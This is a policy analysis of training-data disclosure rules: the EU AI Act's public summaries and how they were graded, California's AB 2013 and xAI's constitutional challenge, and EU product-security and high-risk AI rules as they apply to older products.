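Compliance was poor at first. In December 2025, four months after the duty began for new models, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) quoted everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had disclosed about the training data of their latest models. Each had written only a short passage, with far less than the form required. OpenAI's passage on GPT-5 mentioned only public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers had provided or generated.

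In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries and found four, plus a similar file for Microsoft's Phi-4. They gave each one full, half or no credit on 242 points, such as whether the provider had given both its name and its contact details. They weighted the points by importance and combined them into one percentage for transparency and another for usefulness. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

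A high score means that a provider filled in the form well, not that its answers are true or reveal much. The scorers could see only the documents, and they counted only the questions that applied, so a provider with little to disclose could easily do well. Bria AI scored 95% for usefulness after saying that it had trained its image model only on licensed data, about which the form asks very little. A company using that model would still not know who supplied the pictures. One person scored each summary and a second checked the result, which is less reliable than two people scoring separately.

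Five days after enforcement began, the same research group, AI Accountability Lab, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled. Most named Common Crawl, a public web archive, without giving the version, although each version contains different pages. Some wording was noncommittal. For example, Microsoft said it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

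By December 2026, the number of summaries listed in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had risen to 80, and another 46 models, including GPT-OSS, still appeared to need one. The Lab had graded 64 summaries and given 27 of them a D+ or lower for usefulness, including all six it had graded from OpenAI. The top grades went mainly to small or publicly funded developers, such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. Enforcement has produced more summaries, but those from large companies still lack detail.

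A few of the 80 summaries cover older models and were published well before the deadline. Microsoft has published files for Phi-1, Phi-2 and Phi-3, which date from 2023 and 2024. The Lab hasn't graded these yet, and Phi-4, from December 2024, has the lowest grades on its list. Pleias 1.0 came out in the same month as Phi-4 and earned an A and an A+. Its developer had trained it on an open collection of texts and so already had the information a summary requires. The difference between the two suggests that a model's age matters less than whether its developer kept good records and is willing to publish them. But the sample is tiny, and developers that volunteer early are likely to be those with the best records. The list has no summary for Meta's Llama models of 2023 and 2024, which many other companies have fine-tuned.

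### What a product maker can learn

Suppose the maker of the 2024 packaging machine knows which language model its assistant uses, and the model's provider publishes a summary in 2027. If customers in Poland complain about the assistant, the maker can check whether the training data included Polish. If somebody finds a hidden flaw in an earlier model, the "model dependencies" field may show that the assistant's model was derived from it. The summary should also show whether the provider trained on its users' conversations, which could matter if the assistant repeats personal details.

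A problem in a dataset is hard to trace through the training-data summaries. If researchers discover that someone planted harmful instructions in a public dataset, a product's maker can look for the dataset's name in the model's summary, but it will be there only if the dataset was above the 3% threshold. If the planted pages were in Common Crawl, the maker also needs the version, which most providers have left out. A missing name therefore doesn't prove that the model is unaffected, as it would in a complete software component list.

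The form omits accuracy, known limitations and suitable uses, all of which the American model cards covered. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that such laws leave the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset hidden. A machine builder, for example, would want to know whether a filter for dangerous content also removed safety instructions about chemicals. The form's size ranges are also too broad to help much. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, found SmolLM3, a small open model, in the same top range for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. When xAI published its first summary, for Grok 4.5, it chose the top range for every type of data and reported using all six kinds of source (Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*), so a reader could rule out almost nothing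 about the data's size or sources.

The confidential documentation would be more useful, since it has to cover the model's capabilities and limits. But Article 53 requires model providers to give it to companies that "intend to integrate" the model, and a provider could argue that this excludes a maker that integrated the model in 2024 and no longer sells the machine. The factory that owns the machine has no right to the documentation, and EU rules that might give the owner more information about high-risk products follow a separate timetable.

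When a provider withdraws a model, an assistant that sends questions to the provider's servers stops working that day or switches to a newer model with its own summary. The old summary then matters only for investigating past mistakes. A model stored in the machine keeps running for as long as the machine does. The European Commission tells providers to publish the summary on their website and wherever they distribute the model, but it gives no instructions for models withdrawn before August 2027 and sets no minimum time for keeping a summary online. A provider could argue that it owes nothing for a model it no longer offers, and regulators cannot fine a company that has closed.

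Signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years after a model's release. For a 2024 model, that would be until 2034, and many packaging machines last longer than that. Product makers would be wise to save the summary and any documentation now, and to record the exact model version in each product, because there is no official register to search later and the AI Accountability Lab often found summaries only by accident.

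### The objections from both sides

Authors, publishers and other rightsholders complain that the summaries are too general to show whether a model used their work. They have a strong case, because one purpose of the summary under the Act is to help them exercise their rights. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* called the summaries' practical value to rightsholders uncertain, since providers need not identify individual works. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* complained that the Commission had proposed precise quantities but then replaced them with broad ranges.

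In a pending case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the national court asked the EU's Court of Justice how copyright law applies. In November 2026 the Court's adviser concluded that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, so the questions about training were hypothetical (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). The opinion does not bind the Court. But a publisher cannot easily show that its articles were used for training without evidence from the developer, and the list of domains is the only part of the form that could provide any. The Commission also recommends that providers answer rightsholders' requests about domains missing from the list, but this is voluntary.

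Developers object that detailed disclosure would reveal trade secrets. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the exact mix of data, which may take years of experiments to find, but the form does not ask for the mix. The argument is much weaker against listing domains. Open Future argues that the large developers have all trained on roughly the same public web pages, so full lists would be nearly identical and reveal nothing of competitive value. This remains a guess until somebody publishes a list. Developers may worry more about lawsuits than about competitors, because a list that names a publisher's site would help that publisher sue. The worry is greater for older models, whose developers may have collected their data less carefully.

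The developers' better argument against a retroactive duty is that old records may be lost. A university group that trained a model in 2022 may have spent its grant, lost its staff and kept only the weights. Reconstructing its crawl would use up money for a list that few people might read, and the group might withdraw the model instead. The gap clause seems right for such a group. It suits a large company much less, particularly one that copyright owners have already sued, because courts generally expect litigants to preserve relevant evidence. If that company reports in 2027 that its 2023 data records are unavailable, the AI Office could start by asking what it told the court about them.

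## California's training-data law and the xAI lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, even for systems released as early as 1 January 2022. The EU gave developers of older models until August 2027 to do this, but California gave them no extra time. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the state from enforcing the law. It mainly argues that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets. Manufacturers could make the same arguments against almost any disclosure duty.

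### Which systems the law covers

California's governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024, 15 months before the deadline. The law, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, requires developers to post their training-data documentation on their own websites. After the deadline, they must post it before each new release or substantial modification becomes available to Californians, whether or not users pay.

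The law covers systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a modification is substantial if it materially changes the system's functionality or performance. Retraining and fine-tuning can both count. This test is harder to evade than the version numbers OMB relied on for software attestations, but the developer still has to judge which changes are material.

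The duty is less clear for systems no longer in use. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) treats the law as covering every model released since 2022, "even those no longer regularly used by consumers". However, the duty applies when a system "is made publicly available", so a developer that shut down a 2022 chatbot in 2024 could argue that the duty no longer applies. Household products are a harder case because a model may still run in people's homes after the manufacturer has stopped selling the product.

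According to Goodwin (2025), another law firm, a developer can be a person, a company or a government agency that designs, codes, produces or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use. The statute doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so it doesn't cover a program that only doctors use to draft notes. It doesn't cover the press camera either, because the camera generates no content. It is unclear whether the law covers the packaging machine's assistant, since only the factory's operators use it. The law applies most clearly to consumer products that generate speech, text or images.

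AB 2013 exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to federal agencies. It has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models.

### A product built on somebody else's model

Suppose a company has sold a talking toy in California since late 2023. To make the toy's model, it fine-tuned a downloadable base model on 40,000 dialogues it had paid freelancers to write. The fine-tuning materially changed how the model behaves, so the toymaker is a developer under AB 2013. It would probably not have to publish a training-data summary in the EU, because ordinary fine-tuning uses too little computing power to make it a provider there.

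The summary has to address twelve topics, and the toymaker can answer all of them for its own data.

| Topic | The toymaker's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Freelance writers, who sold it the rights |
| How the data serve the system's purpose | They teach the model to speak simply to children |
| Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | About 40,000 dialogues |
| Types of data points | Written conversations in English |
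| Copyright, trademark or patent protection, or public domain | Protected by copyright |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Bought |
| Personal information | None |
| Aggregate consumer information | None |
| Cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Editors removed unsuitable language |
| Period of collection, and whether it continues | March to June 2023, finished |
| Date of first use in development | July 2023 |
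| Synthetic data | None |

It is unclear whether the toymaker must also describe the base model's data. The law's opening words refer to data "used by the developer to train" the system, which suggests that describing the dialogues would be enough. But the summary has to cover the datasets "used in the development" of the system, which could include everything the base model learned from. xAI raised the question of systems that developers license or adapt from others, but the court declined to answer because xAI had not alleged that it had any such systems.

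The safest course for the toymaker is to name the base model and its exact version, link to the publisher's summary, and mark everything else about the base model's data as unknown. It should not claim that the toy as a whole contains no personal information, because it can only vouch for its own dialogues. The publisher should have a summary, since it also counts as a developer if it has offered the model to Californians since 2022. If the publisher has gone out of business or ignored the law, the toymaker has nothing to link to. Answering "unknown" is reasonable, but AB 2013 does not expressly accept it, because the law has no equivalent of the EU's clause on justified gaps.

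### Enforcement without a penalty clause

AB 2013 sets no penalty for a missing or inadequate summary. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), a legislative committee's analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce AB 2013. The state's Justice Department has asked for money from the Unfair Competition Law's fund to monitor and enforce compliance.

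The Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue over business practices that break other laws, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to decide how many violations one missing web page counts as. If the toymaker had sold 10,000 toys, its maximum penalty could be $2,500 or $25 million, depending on whether the court counted pages or toys. As of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance nor begun enforcement (Sokhansanj 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

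### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published

OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together. According to Popular AI, the disclosure lists public material, partnership data, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and dates the start of collection to about 2018. These categories are close to those in the short passage on GPT-5 that fell far below the EU's requirements. A company that built an OpenAI model into a product in 2023 can't tell from the disclosure how that model's training data differed from that of later models.

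xAI published its disclosure on 30 December 2025 in a document about its safety framework. It also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. xAI described the disclosure as a limited one, made as a precaution, that reveals no trade secrets. Sokhansanj found Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures both high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so", which suggests that Anthropic's says somewhat more.

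Answers this broad require very few records. A developer that reports only categories can cover a model from 2022 as easily as one from 2026, without knowing which datasets went into which model. xAI told the court that compliance costs more for older models, which is probably true of a detailed summary. So far the large developers have avoided that cost by leaving out the detail, and as a result owners of older products have learned almost nothing from the look-back.

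### The request for an injunction

xAI filed its lawsuit on 29 December 2025. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have stopped the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out, he did not rule that the law was constitutional, only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief.

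The state had argued that xAI could not sue because it faced no real threat. Judge Bernal disagreed because xAI had complied only partly and the state would not rule out enforcement, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Weld's *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (2026) reports that the judge asked the state for a further filing after the hearing, and that xAI complained the reply did not properly answer whether the state planned any enforcement. A legislature that passes a similar law for older products should therefore expect a constitutional challenge before anyone pays a fine.

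### The compelled-speech claim

The First Amendment protects the right not to speak, and xAI argued that this right covers facts a company does not want to disclose. Because AB 2013 dictates the content of developers' disclosures, xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI relied partly on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied that test to a California law requiring social-media companies to report on content moderation. It also argued that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favoured some viewpoints over others. Sokhansanj considered this argument weak, since an exemption based on a system's purpose is not obviously a judgement about ideas.

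xAI also argued that the law would fail an easier test, because consumers care about how a model performs and have no use for technical details about its data. It used the look-back as evidence, since a summary for a model that few people still use does little to help anyone choose one.

The state answered that AB 2013 regulates commercial speech, which gets less protection. In its appeal brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), it called facts that help consumers compare AI models "classic commercial speech".

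Judge Bernal accepted this for now. He reasoned that a duty to publish directly to the public normally calls for strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He drew on the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Stolfi*, about an Oregon law requiring drug companies to report on prices. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his example of a consumer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical or scientific data. xAI had also claimed that the law aimed to root out biased data, but he found that this language came from a labour federation that supported the bill.

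Judge Bernal then applied the stricter of two tests for commercial speech, *Central Hudson*, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The more lenient *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case, generally lets a state require factual, uncontroversial statements that are not unduly burdensome, but he declined to use it because the Supreme Court has rarely done so outside misleading advertising. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from a summary. But he added that evidence might show that the summaries have little use or that the state asks for too much, and he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win this claim.

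His reasoning fits products still in use better than products nobody uses. He described the summaries as helping people decide whether to use a model or "rely on information produced by" it. A family that bought the talking toy in 2023 is still making that decision. Nobody relies on a chatbot that closed in 2024, so the state would have to cite some other interest, such as privacy, to justify requiring a summary for it. A look-back limited to products still in use would therefore be easier to defend, and owners would lose little from that limit.

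### The trade-secret claim

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. xAI claimed that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning and refining them, were trade secrets. It said that employees sign confidentiality agreements and can open only the datasets they need. It argued that if rivals learned of a source they lacked, they would obtain it. One example it gave was a legal AI developer that collects court documents from less obvious sites than its competitors use.

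xAI argued that publication would be a taking in itself, because the right to keep others out is the essence of a secret. It also argued that the law fails the balancing test that courts use for regulations, which weighs the economic damage, the owner's investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action.

The look-back matters most in judging what xAI could have expected when it developed its models. xAI started that work in early 2023, before a legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and said it had no notice that it might have to disclose its data. It cited *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which the Supreme Court blocked the government from making a company that had left coal mining in 1965 help pay for retired miners' health care. Sokhansanj agrees that the look-back could strengthen a takings claim. But its effect on xAI is narrow. Grok-1 (November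 2023) and Grok-2 (August 2024) came out before the governor signed the bill, but xAI knew about the duty when it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025.

The leading precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), about test data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given to the government. The Supreme Court found that disclosure could be a taking only for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a statute promised confidentiality. Older data had no such protection, so the age of the information did not decide the case. xAI can rely only on general trade-secret law, which seems weaker than a specific promise. On the other hand, Monsanto submitted its data to get permission to sell pesticides, while xAI has never given California its data.

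California's lawyers said the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Judge Bernal agreed with the second point. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI's complaint conceded that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, and it did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. xAI could return to court with specific evidence, which courts often allow companies to file under seal.

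Developers' existing disclosures help the state. Sokhansanj expects that if the attorney general accepts the ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI will have to show that complying would reveal secrets in a way that it didn't for those companies. xAI has also since filed an EU training-data summary for Grok 4.5 that gives size ranges and types of sources. But the state can't rely too heavily on how little these documents reveal, because to defeat xAI's free-speech claim it must show that the summaries help consumers, and that is harder if it accepts vague ones.

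A component list would raise stronger trade-secret concerns than a summary of data categories, because a list of a manufacturer's datasets and model lineage may come closer to a recipe. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI cites, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report the ingredients of each brand, because rivals could use the lists to copy the products. A disclosure law could let developers redact trade secrets and require them to mark those entries "withheld". SB 53, California's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, allows developers to remove trade secrets from what they publish, but AB 2013 has no such provision.

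### The vagueness claim

A law is unconstitutionally vague if it doesn't give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that developers cannot know whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". The law's twelve topics are not a complete list, so a developer that covers all of them might still fall short. The law also refers to data used for training in one place and data used in development in another, and xAI called the second category much broader.

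The state argued that the law requires only a high-level description. Judge Bernal conceded that "high-level summary" is "not the picture of clarity", but found that the law's list of topics made up for this. He noted that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint. He put off deciding how training data differs from development data until there was evidence of what the legislature meant and how the industry uses the terms.

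The law's loose wording helps developers with poor records, since a company that has lost the details of a 2022 dataset can still truthfully describe it in a sentence. The attorney general could issue guidance that keeps this flexibility for old systems but requires more detail about new ones, such as a separate summary for each model released after the law took effect.

### The appeal, and what it means for older products

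xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Its May 2026 brief called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In its September reply, it added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

Several groups filed briefs supporting the state in July. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compared the summary to "an ingredient label" and asked the court to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against the government, also argued for relaxed review of accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). AI researchers warned in their brief that personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination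 can go unnoticed when training data is undisclosed, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means that the training data included test questions, so the model's scores overstate its ability. This matters to an owner who judges an old product by its published accuracy.

The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. xAI (2026) had told the Supreme Court in a separate brief that the Ninth Circuit's approach to compelled speech had "no limiting principle". The Ninth Circuit had not published a decision by 28 November. The trial court has paused its proceedings, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

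The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, but trial courts in nine western states will have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that nearly any disclosure law could be at risk if the court applies strict scrutiny and finds a violation. A required component list would be equally vulnerable whether the machine was sold in 2021 or 2028. Laws that require reports to a regulator, such as the component lists manufacturers send FDA, might be safer, because Judge Bernal distinguished reports to the government from statements to the public.

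A win for xAI on trade secrets would do the most damage to look-back periods, because the court could protect whatever companies developed before they had notice of a duty to disclose, while leaving later products covered. Legislatures could respond by allowing redactions, having manufacturers file their lists confidentially, or starting the look-back on the day a bill is introduced. A ruling that the law is too vague would be the easiest to repair, because the legislature could define its terms.

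If the state wins, the look-back will survive, but probably without a clear ruling on it. The Ninth Circuit can reject the takings claim just on the ground that xAI described its secrets too generally, and a component supplier with better evidence could then bring the same challenge. The presumption against retroactivity in *Landgraf* doesn't help companies, because the legislature wrote the 2022 date into the law. Transformer reports that even if xAI loses, intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for lawsuits that delay new rules. Such delays would be worse for old products than for new ones, because records can disappear while a duty is on hold.

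### The federal copyright bill

A bill in Congress would have covered older systems than AB 2013 does. Adam Schiff, then a U.S. representative, introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act in April 2024. It would have required anyone who created or significantly altered a training dataset for a generative AI system to send the Register of Copyrights a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted works in it. For new systems, the summary would have been due at least 30 days before release. For systems already available to the public, it would have been due within 30 days of the law taking effect, with no cut-off date like California's. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

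The bill's requirements for older systems were much harder to meet than California's. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether a dataset contains copyrighted material, and they can usually just answer "yes". The bill would have required them to identify the copyrighted works, which include almost every web page, photograph and forum post, because copyright applies as soon as a work is created. A developer that had trained a model on billions of pages in 2021 and deleted the addresses could not have reconstructed the list in 30 days, or perhaps ever. The minimum fine was $5,000, so a large company might well have preferred to pay it.

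The TRAIN Act, which senators introduced in July 2025, would instead let a copyright owner who suspects that a model used their work obtain a subpoena for the training records. The developer of an old model would have to search its records only when it received a subpoena, which would cost far less than documenting everything in advance. But a developer that did not comply would face a presumption that it had copied the work, and one that no longer had its records would have to disprove the copying without them.

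## European product rules and equipment sold before they apply

California's law and the federal copyright bill deal with AI that generates text, images or sound. AI in factories and homes often does a narrower task, such as detecting a hand near a blade. Two broad European Union laws cover many such products. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, sets security rules for hardware and software that exchange data with a device or network. The AI Act, which also requires the training-data summaries for large models, has separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, including many that protect people's safety. Both laws exempt most products already on the market until someone changes them significantly, but they distinguish old products from new ones differently.

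### Which products need a component list

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to draw up an SBOM and keep it in the technical file, the documents that show how a product meets the rules. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level components, which the product's own code calls directly. Log4j often sat several layers deeper, so an SBOM that meets only this minimum could miss a component with a similar flaw. Market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules in each country, can demand the SBOM, but customers have no right to it. The Act doesn't mention base models or training data, so an AI camera's SBOM could name the library that runs its vision model but omit where the model came from.

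For physical products, whether the rules apply depends on when each unit goes on the market. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance that the European Commission published on 27 July 2026, explains that an old design does not exempt new units. A manufacturer that designed a controller in 2019 and still sells it in 2028 must assess its security risks, though it may not have to redesign the controller if the existing protections are adequate. For downloadable software, later downloads of the same version count as part of its first release, so a version released before the deadline should stay exempt.

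Units sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act unless somebody substantially modifies them on or after that date. Under the European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026, a manufacturer whose update counted as a substantial modification would have had to comply with the whole Act. Orrick reports that the final guidance no longer requires the entire product to comply if it was sold before the deadline. Manufacturers therefore have less reason to avoid updating old equipment, but the resulting list of components may cover only the part they changed. The guidance isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act more strictly.

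Repairs can produce the same patchwork. In one example from the draft, the communication chip fails in 2028 in an industrial controller sold in 2026. An identical replacement is exempt. If the manufacturer no longer makes that chip and supplies a newer design, the new chip has to comply with the Act, but the repaired controller stays exempt as long as its purpose and security risks are unchanged. Only the replacement chip in that controller would then have an SBOM.

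Under the draft, manufacturers of older products were also expected to be able to show the authorities that their updates were not substantial, and a documented risk assessment was recommended for this. This gives a company a reason to find out what is in an old product only if it still updates that product.

### Reporting a flaw without a list

The Act's reporting rules already cover products that were on the market before December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting in their products. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation and provide more detail within 72 hours. Its final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix is available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the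 EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users, which is the main benefit for the owner of an old machine.

Under this retroactive duty, owners learn of an attack but do not get an inventory they can search beforehand. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, notes that reporting continues after support ends, but the duty to fix vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period. The Act does not require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities in exempt products at all. A factory may therefore receive a warning and have to protect the machine on its own, as hospitals did with their Contec monitors.

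According to *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, a manufacturer deciding whether a flaw in a third-party component is reportable must find out whether its product contains the vulnerable code, whether an attacker can reach that code, and whether anyone is exploiting it in that product. An SBOM shows only what the product contains, but without that information engineers don't know which products to examine further.

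Suppose a controller manufacturer has 40 firmware versions in use and no lists of their components, and attackers start exploiting a common network library. If checking one version takes eight hours, checking all 40 takes 320 hours of work, or eight working days for five engineers. If complete lists showed the library in six versions, checking those would take 48 hours of work, or a little over one working day for the same engineers.

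The slower company would not necessarily miss its deadline, because the 24 hours start only when an initial assessment has established with reasonable certainty that attackers are exploiting the flaw in the company's own product. SCHUTZWERK adds that manufacturers must assess suspicious signals without delay, but the assessment has no fixed time limit. A company with poor records can therefore take longer before its clock starts, and one that never investigates its old products may never become "aware" of anything. Proving such neglect would be difficult. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reports that the official reporting platform doesn't yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so an authority would have to reconstruct the date from the company's own files.

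Fines for breaking the reporting rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although the authorities can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. SC Media UK's *EU Cyber Resilience Act to impose new software security obligations* calls the Act a significant challenge for organisations that cannot quickly establish what software they have. A fixed deadline for the initial search, perhaps ten working days, would push those organisations harder to prepare lists for older products than the 24-hour deadline does.

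A warning can also fail to reach the makers of other products with the same flaw. Manufacturers must normally tell a component's maker about a vulnerability they find in it, but Addleshaw Goddard reports that this duty lapses when the component no longer has a maintainer. If a subcontractor sold the same vision software to four camera companies and then closed, a company that finds a flaw has no maintainer to tell and may not know who the other three are.

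### New dates for high-risk AI

The AI Act's high-risk rules come closer to requiring an AI component list. Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation that describes where the training data came from and any third-party pre-trained systems they used. The documentation is for regulators, while customers receive instructions that cover accuracy and known limits.

Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and education. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts, toys and medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The legislators said that technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and keeping the old date would have raised costs too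 much. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission had wanted the rules to start only once it confirmed that standards were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council of national governments both insisted on fixed dates.

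Under Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design undergoes "significant changes" after the relevant date. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and the authorities that use it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The article has no provision for lost records. A company that sold a benefits-screening tool to a city in 2019 and has since deleted the training data may have to retrain the tool on documented data or withdraw it.

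### One unit that covers the rest

The amendments also clarified what "already on the market" means. According to a recital (one of the numbered explanations that precede a law's articles), once one unit has been lawfully sold, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. The provider can keep selling them without extra certification as long as the design stays the same.

The rule arguably leaves a loophole. Suppose a lift company makes a sensor that uses AI to stop doors from closing on people. It installs the first one in July 2028 and sells the same model until July 2038, and each sensor lasts 20 years. None of these sensors would need the AI Act's technical documentation, and the last could run until 2058. If the exemption had covered only units sold before August 2028, the last undocumented sensor would have been retired in 2048. Companies also have a reason to rush one unit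 onto the market before the deadline and then avoid improving the model.

The legislators said they wanted to give providers enough time and to clarify the rules for systems already on the market. The need for time is a weak argument for exempting a sensor the company makes in 2035, because the delay to August 2028 already allows for the late standards. Clarity is a better reason, because without the rule, two identical sensors from the same production run could need different paperwork if one left the warehouse a week later, and the company would have to certify a design it had already sold lawfully. But the EU accepts that result for cybersecurity, where each new physical unit has to meet the rules in force when it goes on the market.

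Gaps in old records are also much harder to excuse when a company still makes the sensor, because it presumably still has engineers, suppliers and customers it can question. Legislators could, for example, have let providers sell unchanged models for another three years and then required documentation for new units, while keeping sensors already installed in lifts exempt.

Companies can't be sure how far they can rely on the rule, because Article 111(2) itself doesn't mention types, models or first units. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override an article. The recital is also inconsistent about small changes. It exempts later units as long as the design "remains unchanged", but also says that a "significant change" triggers full compliance. A company that replaces a discontinued lens in 2031 would have to guess which test applies.

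### Which changes end the exemption

Under both laws, modifying a product can trigger the requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act treats a modification as substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the essential security requirements or changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. The version number does not matter, unlike in OMB's rule for software attestations. The draft guidance gave the example of adding a "remember me" login, which stores credentials on the device. This small feature is a substantial modification if the original risk assessment did not consider theft of those credentials. Adding machine control to a monitoring system is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned and assessed that function from the start.

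The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the rules before sale) and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 111(2) uses the term "significant changes", which a recital in the original Act treats as equivalent in substance. The two laws give different answers for three common changes.

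| Change to an older product | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act's high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch that corrects a coding error | Not substantial, because it lowers the risk and leaves the purpose alone | Not substantial if the system's decisions stay the same |
| Model retrained on new data for the same task | Usually not substantial if it adds no connections or outside services | Probably substantial if accuracy or the kind of training data changes materially |
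| Base model swapped for another | Depends on whether the new model brings new security risks | Almost certainly substantial, since the training data, behaviour and limits all change |

Security patches can be exceptions. In another of the draft's examples, a patch fixes a weakness by replacing a product's built-in handling of encryption keys with an outside company's service. The patch is substantial because it adds a dependency and sends data to new places. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the final guidance kept this principle and extended it to updates that increase an existing risk.

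Retraining is the hardest of the three changes to classify for an old AI system. A provider that certifies a system in 2029 can describe planned retraining in its assessment, and retraining within that plan won't count as a modification. A system from 2021 never had an assessment under the AI Act, so it has no such plan. Read literally, the Act would end the old system's exemption after any retraining that affects compliance, even if the same retraining would not count as a modification of a newer system whose provider had planned it. Regulators could avoid this by accepting retraining plans from the provider's earlier safety documents.

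A company that replaces a product's base model may have to document training data under the AI Act without having to produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), because the Cyber Resilience Act covers only changes to a product's security or purpose. Adding a network connection to the same product may require an SBOM but no information about the model. Owners would learn the most about a product that undergoes both changes.

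### The press camera from 2021 to 2036

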